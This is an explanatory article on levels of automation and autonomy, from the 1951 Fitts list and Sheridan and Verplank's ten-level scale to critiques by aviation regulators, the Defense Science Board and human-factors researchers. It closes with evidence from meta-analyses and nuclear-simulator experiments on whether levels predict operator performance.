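# Autonomy levels and task-based models: describing who controls what between people and AI tools

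## What are autonomy levels and where do they come from?

An autonomy level is a rank on a scale that runs from work a person does entirely by hand to work a machine does entirely by itself. Engineers, regulators and researchers use such scales to summarize how a person and a machine share a job, and whether the person can still step in. The best-known scale has ten ranks and dates from a 1978 study of undersea robots. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, usually call an autonomy level a "level of automation".

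Automation means that a machine does work that a person did or could do, whereas autonomy is how far a system's design or permissions let it act without a person's involvement. An aircraft's autopilot automates holding a heading, but it holds only the heading the pilot has set, and only while the pilot leaves it on.

In everyday speech, "autonomy" also covers ability, which causes much confusion. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate self-sufficiency, which is working without outside help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient. Their example for self-directedness is the Mars rover, which had little of it because NASA's engineers kept it under tight control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, a trading program may be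 able to place orders but not be allowed to place any without a trader's signature. Autonomy levels mostly describe what a machine is permitted to do, so a low level is poor evidence that the machine is incapable, and a high level doesn't prove that it is skilled.

### The Fitts list

A list came before ranked autonomy levels. It appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan that ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University delivered in March 1951 to the board developing new air navigation and traffic control equipment for the United States. The psychologists wanted general grounds for deciding which parts of the job should go to people and which to machines, a problem engineers now call function allocation.

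They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines, in their view, were better at responding quickly, smoothly and powerfully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Later writers called this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

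Fitts and colleagues heavily qualified their list. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and that designers would need much more specific data on how well people and machines perform each task. Those data were slow to come. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, cite a 1985 review in which Price still found a "general weakness of applicability" in methods of function allocation, because the methods assumed that such data existed. In a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan calls the list out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories it assigned to people. He adds that several international meetings have failed to agree on a replacement.

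The 1951 report also contains a rough scale. Fitts and colleagues sketched four possible traffic control systems:

- a fully automatic system, in which people only build and maintain the equipment;
- an automatic system that people monitor, ready to take over;
- a semi-automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions;
- a system in which people keep primary control and have better displays and computers to help them.

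For this reason or others, Jamieson and Skraaning credit the report with introducing levels of automation along with the list.

Of the four, Fitts and colleagues worried most about the automatic system with human monitors. They argued that people who watch equipment that seldom fails grow bored and inattentive, and that a controller cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They preferred to have machines monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, wrote in the foreword that readers might well dispute the claim that people monitor badly, and that research could settle the question.

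### The ten levels of 1978

Sheridan had met the problem in work on undersea teleoperators, which are vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of these vehicles when searching for objects under water, handling them and bringing them up. No robot could yet do the whole job alone. Johnson and colleagues recount that Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet had the devices this required, or the understanding to build them.

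That left the ground between manual control and full automation. One of their proposals was supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it. The other was a scale of levels, which Sheridan, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains as a reply to the popular idea that a system either was automated or was not. In the short form that most later writers use, the levels run as follows:

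1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and carries it out.
2. The computer sets out all the options, and the person chooses.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a short list.
4. The computer recommends a single option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person has approved it.
6. The computer goes ahead with its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
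7. The computer acts without asking and always reports to the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts without asking and reports only when the person requests a report.
9. The computer acts without asking and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the person.

Up to level 4, the computer can only influence the person's choice. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the computer acts, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards.

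Suppose an operator on a ship is supervising an undersea arm, and the computer proposes to close a valve. At level 5, the valve stays open until she approves, even if she is busy with another vehicle or unsure. This delays the work, and if the valve is leaking oil, the consequences may be worse than lost time.

At level 6 the computer displays the same proposal with a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, and closes the valve when the countdown ends unless she objects. She has to notice the message, judge whether the proposal is sound and object, all within half a minute. If she isn't paying attention, the computer can carry out a bad proposal, whereas at level 5 her inattention would have delayed a good one.

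The computer may be identical at levels 5 and 6, with the same sensors and the same skill at choosing. Only its permission differs, but the operator needs different things from it. At level 5 she needs enough information to approve for a good reason, and the danger is that she approves out of habit. At level 6 she needs a warning she cannot miss and enough time to think before the computer acts. Fitts and colleagues cite flight experiments in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a correcting movement once they could see their instruments. That was a trained response to a familiar kind of problem, and judging an unfamiliar plan presumably takes far longer. The 1978 wording of level 6 had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the later wording offers only a restricted time for a veto.

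The short list left out more than that phrase. Johnson and colleagues describe the original table, which ran to three pages. It had a column describing each level, a column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing which step led to which. The table used a small set of steps: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 this way, adding a reporting step from level 8 so that one diagram holds every element. The person asks for options and the computer gets them; the person asks for a selection and the computer makes one; the person approves the action and the computer starts it; the person asks what happened and the computer reports. The diagram shows what both the person and the computer do, whereas the computer is the subject of nearly every line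 in the short list.

The original title limited the levels to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full automation of one choice and did not imply that a whole mission was automated. Years later, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected" (quoted by Johnson and colleagues).

### Four stages, each with its own level

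Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) popularised the one-line list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and also proposed a substantial change to the scheme. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage gets its own level, so a system has four levels instead of the single one it had on the 1978 scale.

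A single scale would probably put the following two cargo ships somewhere in the middle, even though their captains face quite different problems. On the first ship, software gathers the weather forecasts, estimates the fuel use and storm risk of every route, and offers the captain the best three. A helmsman then steers by hand. Acquisition and analysis are highly automated, the decision is at about level 3, and action is manual. On the second ship, the captain reads the forecasts and picks the route, and an autopilot steers. The first captain may never learn of a route that the software discarded, while the second knows the weather well but may be slow to notice that the autopilot has drifted off course.

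Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They assumed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that the ten levels had dealt mainly with authority, meaning who makes the final decision, and that the 2000 model extended the same levels to perceiving and acting.

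### What automation leaves to the person

Almost every study of levels uses the terms situation awareness and workload. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. Workload is how much attention and effort the job demands of a person at a given time. Designers often automate to reduce workload, but this may also reduce situation awareness, because a person who no longer does the work stops following it. Intermediate levels of automation seemed to be a possible solution. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes how researchers had long treated each task as belonging either to the person or to the machine, and had only recently begun to study intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved.

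The classic statement of the worry is an older paper, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It discusses process plants, where automatic controls handle normal running and an operator stands by for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argued that the designer may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leaves them every task the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

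Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has since only monitored the process may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before they take control, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and the alarm probably means that the process needs unusual handling. The operator must then do the hardest part of the job while out of practice and short of information.

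Watching is no easier to do well. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty arises when a company has installed a computer because it decides better than the operator does, since it is then unclear by what standard the operator should check its decisions.

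Bainbridge suggested that a plant that can stop cheaply should shut down automatically. Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, as with an aircraft in flight, she recommended that operators get regular practice, either by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. The most successful automation may therefore require the most training, because operators so rarely need to step in. She also agreed with writers who found the Fitts list insufficient, because assigning each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, ignores how the two work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated.

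Her argument, based on earlier studies and experience in plants, gives good reasons to expect trouble when a highly automated system fails. The paper does not compare one level with another, so a designer cannot use it to find the level at which the trouble begins.

### What people use levels for

People have since used the 1978 scale in four ways, not all of which it was built for. The first is to describe designs. Cummings found that levels helped engineers with little training in human factors to picture the range of possible designs, and gave them a language for comparing rival design philosophies. Researchers now propose similar scales for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal.

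Design is a more demanding use of levels, because the designer has to pick one and build to it. Critics complained that the scale offered no guidance on how to do this. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original report was never meant to provide any, and Cummings likewise says that levels were never meant as rigid design criteria.

Regulators use autonomy levels to help decide who is responsible for what. A familiar example is the driving automation levels that the standards body SAE International first published in 2014.

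The most demanding use of autonomy levels is to predict how well a system's operator will perform, how much the operator will know about the situation and how heavy the workload will be. These predictions can be tested and may turn out false, and Jamieson and Skraaning report a "frustrating discrepancy" between what such models predict and what observers find in real life. A scale that fails at prediction could still work well as a vocabulary.

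Critics of levels use two other approaches. A task-based model describes shared work by its goals, workflow and tasks, then assigns people and machines to each task. This has a precedent in the 1951 report, where Fitts and colleagues held that research on any job should begin with a detailed analysis of the job's purpose and what its operators need to know and do. A joint-activity account treats person and machine as doing one piece of work together, with each one's actions depending on the other's over a series of actions. People who use this account examine whether each can observe, predict and direct the other.

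## What does a single level leave out?

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on levels of automation and their usefulness to designers. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the opening paper, and other researchers replied. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged complaints that designers should not use some of the levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. He still defended levels, partly because they are "handy" and nobody has a suitable replacement ready, as Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the field should at least consider giving levels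 up.

Part of this dispute is about experiments on how well people perform at each level. The rest is conceptual, and much of it predates the special issue. Critics think a level, as a single number, leaves out facts that designers and operators need.

### Features that combine freely

Pilots can switch an airliner's automatic flight features on or off separately. A flight director computes how to steer and displays this to the pilot, an autopilot moves the controls, and an autothrottle sets the engine power. In guidance on manual flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) encourages airlines to let pilots practise with different combinations of these features and gives five examples.

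| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Steers without computed guidance and sets the power |
| On | Off | Off | Steers by computed guidance and sets the power |
| Off | Off | On | Steers without computed guidance and monitors the power |
| On | Off | On | Steers by computed guidance and monitors the power |
| On | On | Off | Monitors the steering and sets the power |

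The combination with everything off belongs at the bottom of any ladder, but only some of the combinations above it can be ranked against each other. One combination is clearly more automated than another if it automates everything the other does and more. By this test, a flight director plus an autothrottle ranks above a flight director alone. However, a flight director alone ranks neither above nor below an autothrottle alone, because they help with different things. Mathematicians call this a partial order. Some pairs have no ranking, so anyone who wants a ladder has to invent the missing rankings.

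A working group that reported to the FAA in 2013 found that several airlines had first based their automation policies on rigidly defined levels. After training crews and flying under these policies, the airlines concluded that levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They rewrote the policies so that pilots could use whatever combination of automation suited the situation. The working group relied on interviews and other references, and its finding covers several airlines rather than the whole industry. The finding is good evidence that ranked levels fitted the cockpit badly, but it doesn't show whether flights became safer without them.

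The difference matters when pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing. Some airlines told such crews to turn all of it off and fly by hand until they had sorted out the problem. The working group thought this might be too simple, since on some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. The simple rule has some merit, though, because a confused crew has little attention to spare for deciding which systems to leave on.

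A later advisory committee, ACT ARC, agreed with the airlines that had dropped levels. Its *Recommendation 16-10*, sent to the FAA in 2016, urges airlines to treat automated systems as a set of tools for managing the flight path and to give pilots detailed guidance on combining them. The committee noted that some airlines had only supplied "levels of automation" and left crews to decide which to use and when.

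Oil drilling provides a second case, with thinner evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning recount a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers at which Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, presented two well-known sets of levels. A technical group on drilling automation had been discussing them for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was there, checked that he had understood, Chapman answered that levels were an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is one critic's recollection of one meeting and doesn't include the engineers' reasons, but it suggests that the cockpit is not an isolated case.

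The four-stage model of 2000 has ten levels per stage, so one task has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible profiles, while a single scale has ten ranks. If the rank describes only who decides, each rank covers 1,000 profiles, because the other three stages can take any value. Averaging the four levels still groups different profiles together, since 670 of them have an average of exactly 5.5.

These totals exaggerate the practical problem. Nobody would build most of the 10,000 systems, and some levels make little sense at some stages. For example, it is hard to see what it would mean to veto a thermometer reading. But even if a designer found only 100 of the systems sensible, a single ten-level scale would still have to cover all 100.

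An obvious fix is to use several scales, as the four-stage model does. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that researchers could rank each stage or each system function separately, or let the level change with circumstances. But they worry that each added scale brings researchers closer to describing every system as a unique case, which makes general rules about levels less useful for designing the next system.

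### The people around the machine

Military planners went further and used levels as a roadmap for developing unmanned vehicles. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense reviewed many of the studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded. It found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended that the department abandon levels.

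The task force's main complaint was that levels direct attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the people who operate and supervise it. A planner who uses levels asks which functions the vehicle needs to reach the next level. The task force thought this produced brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions and badly outside them. People then had to handle what the designs could not, and the military needed extra staff.

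It also objected that a vehicle's level can change over time and differ between functions at the same moment. For example, a reconnaissance drone may fly itself between points on a map while an operator aims its camera and a commander changes the list of targets. Its navigation is highly automated, its camera work is not, and people alone choose the targets. An hour later the drone may be landing itself, or the operator may have taken over the steering because of bad weather. One can therefore give the drone's level only for a particular function at a particular moment.

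In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed looking at a design in three ways:

- by the people it serves, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission;
- by the phases of the mission, since the best division of work at take-off may be wrong later on;
- by the trade-offs it makes, such as performing best in expected conditions against coping with surprises.

The Board offered this framework as a candidate and a starting point, and did not test it against autonomy levels in an experiment. The Board's conclusion is the judgement of a panel that had read the studies and heard from the armed services.

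Defenders of the original scale can accept much of this, since Sheridan never meant the scale to guide design. The Board largely agrees with him. It says the scale was a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, and that planners misread it as a series of increasingly difficult milestones. The Board's criticism therefore applies more to the roadmaps than to the 1978 report.

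Johnson and colleagues go further and find the scale incomplete even as a description. At level 6 the computer must inform the person in time for her to stop it, yet the original table contains no step for stopping. To use her veto, the person has to watch and assess while the computer prepares to act, and a sequence of steps hides the fact that both are working at once. The table also covers only work that the person starts and the computer reports back on. That suits a supervisor with a simple machine, but it leaves out the many jobs in which the computer needs something from the person, such as a constraint it had no way to detect.

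They also doubt that the levels run in order. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what it has thrown out, the computer may have more power over the outcome than the person who makes the choice, even though finding options seems like a lesser job than choosing among them. Similarly, whether starting an action matters more than reporting it depends on the action and on what there is to report.

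The top of the scale also depends on how the task is defined. Johnson and colleagues use the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's competition for driverless vehicles. A vehicle that finished the course was fully autonomous at that task, but it could not have gone to the shop for groceries. Some vehicles that failed could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They too would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough, so "level 10" needs the task stated next to it, as it was in the title of the 1978 table.

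### The substitution myth

When a designer moves a task from a person to a machine and raises the level accordingly, the rest of the person's job can change too. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the mistaken idea that machine activities "simply can be substituted for human activities" with no other effect on the system (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002). Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) use this definition in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* and argue that levels encourage the myth.

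Usually, the person's remaining tasks change and new ones appear. Before take-off, pilots need speeds and other figures that depend on the aircraft's weight. When an airline's central office computes these and sends them to the cockpit, the pilots have less to calculate and fewer chances to make a mistake. But airlines told the FAA working group that pilots who no longer did the sums seemed to lose their feel for whether a number was about right. The sums had also served as a check, and some of the airlines were looking for a quick test to catch large errors instead, which would be a new task.

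Entering a route into the flight computer changes the job in a similar way. The work goes smoothly if the flight follows the plan, but one airline said only one flight in ten did. Air traffic control changed something on the rest, and the crew might then have to reprogram the computer and check the new entries, sometimes close to landing. The working group concluded that automated systems may reduce workload in much of normal flying but add to it when the situation is already demanding.

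The working group interviewed flight instructors, who described a stranger example. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that can warn pilots of nearby traffic and tell them how to avoid it. After an engine failure, the procedure is to switch the system to warnings only. In the simulator, crews would practise an engine failure and leave the system in that mode. The instructors would later present them with another aircraft on a collision course. Crews commonly did nothing, even when the other aircraft was in plain view. The instructors believed that training had conditioned pilots to wait for the system's instruction. Designers had added the system as a backup to the pilots' own lookout, but for these crews it had become the main defence. A designer who thought of the system as only an added layer of protection would have missed this problem. The instructors gave impressions rather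 than counts, so we can't say how common it is in real flights.

Bradshaw and colleagues draw on earlier research to set out a table of such disappointments. Automation is meant to free people's attention, but it may give them more activities to keep track of. It is also meant to reduce the knowledge people need, but operators have to learn how the machine behaves and may lack the context to make the decisions it hands back. They also cite Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, which says that organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work until the system is again at its limit. The Defense Science Board's account of military drones fits this law rather well. Planners originally expected about 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol of an "unmanned" aircraft. The two accounts are not fully independent,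 since Woods is an author of the myths paper and the Board cites his research.

Even so, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) credits automation with reducing losses of control, mid-air collisions and crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground, while warning that it has brought new risks. People can also use levels without believing the myth, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did in their four-stage model. The narrower objection that remains is that a level describes how much the machine does but not which new tasks a designer should expect.

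### Who could do the task

A level describes who does the work or who has permission to do it. It is often just as important to know who could do it if they had to.

The FAA framework starts from the principle that "specific tasks are automated, rather than the aircraft itself", and sorts the automation of each task into one of four categories. It defines the categories by what the automation can do, whether the pilot must supervise it, and whether the pilot can do the task.

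| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Suppose two aircraft both have software that manages the fuel without supervision. In ordinary conditions, nobody could tell them apart by watching who does the work. In the first, which is "alternative", the pilot has controls for moving fuel between tanks and takes over in conditions that the software can't handle. In the second, which is "autonomous", the pilot has no such controls. The FAA expects the second aircraft's software to recognise and handle every possible operating condition, because nobody can step in. The first aircraft's software can be less capable, but its pilot has to know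 how to manage the fuel and stay in practice.

A person can also have the controls without being able to use them well. The FAA notes that pilots' proficiency depends on how often they do a task. A pilot who hasn't managed fuel by hand for three years still counts as a fallback in the table, but may manage it poorly in flight. Bainbridge makes this point about the operator who has become a beginner again.

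A single level also leaves out the machine's competence. Bradshaw and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes. Over-trust is allowing a machine to act freely when it isn't competent enough, and under-reliance is holding back a machine that is. Permission to act first and report afterwards may be sensible for one machine and reckless for another, but both are at level 7, so you can't tell from the level whether someone has made a mistake.

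The FAA's framework still uses levels, in that its four categories run from less automation to more. But the FAA now ranks individual tasks instead of the whole aircraft, and records more facts about each rank. That may be about as much as a system of levels can be improved while still ranking automation.

### Steps and continuums

Another complaint is that levels put sharp boundaries where none exist. In *Enough Fluff*, a critique of how people in aviation talk about automation, Kaliardos (2022) examines three categories that his employer, the FAA, had proposed for air taxis and similar aircraft. A human "within the loop" is always in direct control of the systems. A human "on the loop" supervises them actively and can take full control. A human "over the loop" monitors them passively, and the automation indicates when and how to act.

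Kaliardos shows that the middle category could cover almost anything. Pilots of today's airliners engage the automation, supervise it and take direct control when they need to, so they seem to be both on the loop and within it. They also act in response to alerts, which sounds like being over the loop. If an ordinary airliner fits all three categories, a rule that depended on the category would be hard to apply. He adds that FAA specialists approving an aircraft design analyse separate functions, possibly hundreds of them, rather than use automation categories, which hide details they need.

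Kaliardos makes a similar point about SAE International's six levels of driving automation. Driving involves steering, controlling speed, and responding to objects and events. Each can happen normally or as a fallback after something fails, which makes six cases. For each, someone or something may also have to judge whether conditions are suitable, which makes twelve, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. If either the person or the machine could take each of the 24, there would be more than 16 million ways to divide the work. Most would be absurd, but six levels can describe very few of the rest. Kaliardos accepts that the simplification may suit SAE's purpose, which is to describe cars rather than prescribe how to build them. He also thinks categories have been useful in research.

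The Defense Science Board likewise calls autonomy a continuum, from human control of every decision to broad delegation under high-level supervision. Critics tend to conflate this point with the complaint about mixed functions, but the two problems need different solutions. Adding steps would fix a single scale that is too coarse, but no number of steps along one line will capture autonomy if it has many dimensions, as the cockpit example suggests.

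A description that treated everything as a matter of degree would miss that some of the steps between levels are real. The operator must approve a proposal at level 5, but at level 6 she has only a limited time to veto it. Extending that time from thirty seconds to a whole day would make her job far easier. However long the limit, though, her silence would still count as consent, which it does not at level 5.

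Researchers who want to keep levels have mostly tried to refine or supplement them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber called for finer-grained models. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that both simpler and more elaborate versions of his own model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. His model uses the degree of automation, which combines how many stages a machine handles with how fully it handles each. Endsley's (2018) talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, still included a five-step scale from "fully human" to "fully autonomous". Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will make the models' predictions more accurate, because they suspect that the problem is the underlying concept.

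### Questions that levels do not raise

Jamieson and Skraaning's most distinctive objection is that thinking in levels narrows the questions designers ask. It suggests one kind of answer to how automation should interact with people, which is to raise or lower the level and then measure performance, situation awareness and workload. They interpret earlier criticism as a reaction to that narrowing, including criticism from Dekker and Woods, who mocked this approach as "abracadabra" in 2002.

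Jamieson and Skraaning give an example from planning how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants. Such a plant might contain many automated agents, each responsible for a pump, a valve or a larger subsystem. The designers had to decide whether operators should deal with each agent separately or with one overall agent that represented the rest, and who in the crew should communicate with it. If one operator deals with the agent privately, the others are interrupted less but may not know what it has been told to do. If the exchange is open, everyone can follow it, but it is more distracting. Two plants could differ in both respects and have the same level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels.

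No single tool covers every question, and a designer who uses a scale can still think about crews. But a field has limited time and money, and researchers tend to study what their models contain. Jamieson and Skraaning apply the same caution to the alternatives. They say that teamwork and trust almost certainly matter, but that researchers who fixed on either one alone would close off other possibilities, as the focus on levels did.

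Kaber argues that levels are the best researchers have to offer, and that designers shouldn't lose them before something better exists. Jamieson and Skraaning call this false and say it impedes the search for alternatives. They are surely right that a lack of alternatives doesn't make a model's predictions any better, and in a safety-critical design a bad prediction may be worse than none. Kaber's argument is stronger where people use levels only as shorthand, since a rough term that everyone knows can be useful. Even there, a replacement need not be another general theory. The airlines that gave up levels managed by describing the features on their own aircraft and letting pilots combine them.

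## Do autonomy levels predict how well people perform?

Human-factors researchers predict that as designers automate more of a task, people will perform better and have less to do while the automation works. They also predict that when it fails, people will cope worse than they would have with less automation, because they will have lost track of the situation. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. According to a NASA course, the harm should be greatest the first time the automation fails.

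Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) With a more automated version, surgeons should work faster and more accurately as long as the software is right. If it makes a mistake, they should do worse than surgeons using a less automated version.

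If designers could rely on this prediction, they would know something about a system's benefits and risks before building it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) still presents it as a general effect of automation on people. Whether it holds for trained professionals doing realistic work has been in dispute since at least 2018.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked other researchers for unpublished reports. They kept the 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

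They then ranked the degrees of automation, counting one system as more automated than another if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. These rules can't rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage, the same difficulty airlines had with cockpit features. None of the 18 studies compared two such systems.

For each study, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how far the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. They treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied. Suppose people perform significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which tie. Two pairs come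 in the same order in both rankings and none are reversed. The automation ranking has three untied pairs and the performance ranking has two, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

The averages across studies came out as follows. The p-values are one-sided, meaning that they test only for an effect in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
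| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Second task, after the automation breaks down | 3 | 0 | – |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is clear, but the rest of the prediction has weaker support. Five studies found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Two of the 12 workload studies found that people felt much busier with more automation. One-sided tests are defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but with two-sided tests only the routine result would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

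Onnasch and colleagues found a stronger pattern in six studies whose conditions ranged from automation that analyses information to automation that helps choose an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. They also doubted the older hope that a medium level of automation would give the benefits without the drawbacks, since each increase seemed to add some risk.

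The advice may be sound, but the evidence for the −0.90 is weak. Only two of the six studies appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and two members of the team, Onnasch and Manzey, co-authored both. The scoring is also coarse. In a study with two conditions, any statistically significant difference gives a tau of +1 or −1, however small, while a large difference gives 0 if the study had too few participants to confirm it.

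### Four studies without students

In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pulled out the other four and looked at them separately.

| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, on a task outside their expertise (2009) | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, on a futuristic task (2007) | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
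| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots (2001) | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the pilots did better with more automation, and the first group did worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the prediction had little evidence behind it in complex work. They suggested that it might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, and complained that the meta-analysis didn't warn designers about this limit. Wickens and colleagues accept that the shortage of real operators was a drawback.

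These four studies are poor evidence against the prediction, though. A zero means only that a study found no significant difference, and the 2009 study had just six participants, while the 2007 study had three in each condition. Only one of the four measured what happened after a breakdown, which matters most for safety. The re-reading therefore shows that the prediction was largely untested on professionals, not that it had failed.

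### The nuclear simulator experiment

A later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), analysed an experiment on professionals in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had run the experiment in 2002 for other purposes.

Eight crews of licensed operators each worked under four conditions. In one, they followed their procedures manually. In the other three, they used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task and can take over some of the work. Each of these three conditions had a different degree of automation.

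Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. The researchers then introduced another disturbance, such as an electrical fault, and later an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble again. The four scenarios differed in which valve stuck and what the disturbance was.

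More automation did not significantly change how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the task or how heavy they found the workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and the effect was large. The researchers measured awareness by asking operators after each scenario how important various plant readings had been, then comparing their answers with those of experts.

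The operators' own opinions were less favourable to automation. They reported that as the system did more, cooperation with it got worse and they had more of the difficulties associated with being "out of the loop", or losing touch with a process that a machine is running.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning compare this experiment with three others from nuclear simulators. In another 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance in failures. Most of those participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 study, automation started up a whole plant and brought it to half power while operators dealt with faults. Of 144 cases, process experts identified 17 in which operators had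 probably fallen out of the loop, but closer study did not show the expected loss of performance.

The remaining study, from 1998, raises doubts about whether researchers can measure the degree of automation in realistic work. Three specialists had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, how long they ran and how often people stepped in. None of their formulas matched the specialists' judgement, and by choosing a suitable formula they could justify almost any classification. This problem doesn't arise in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the degree of automation, but it would for anyone who wanted to apply the laboratory results to a working plant.

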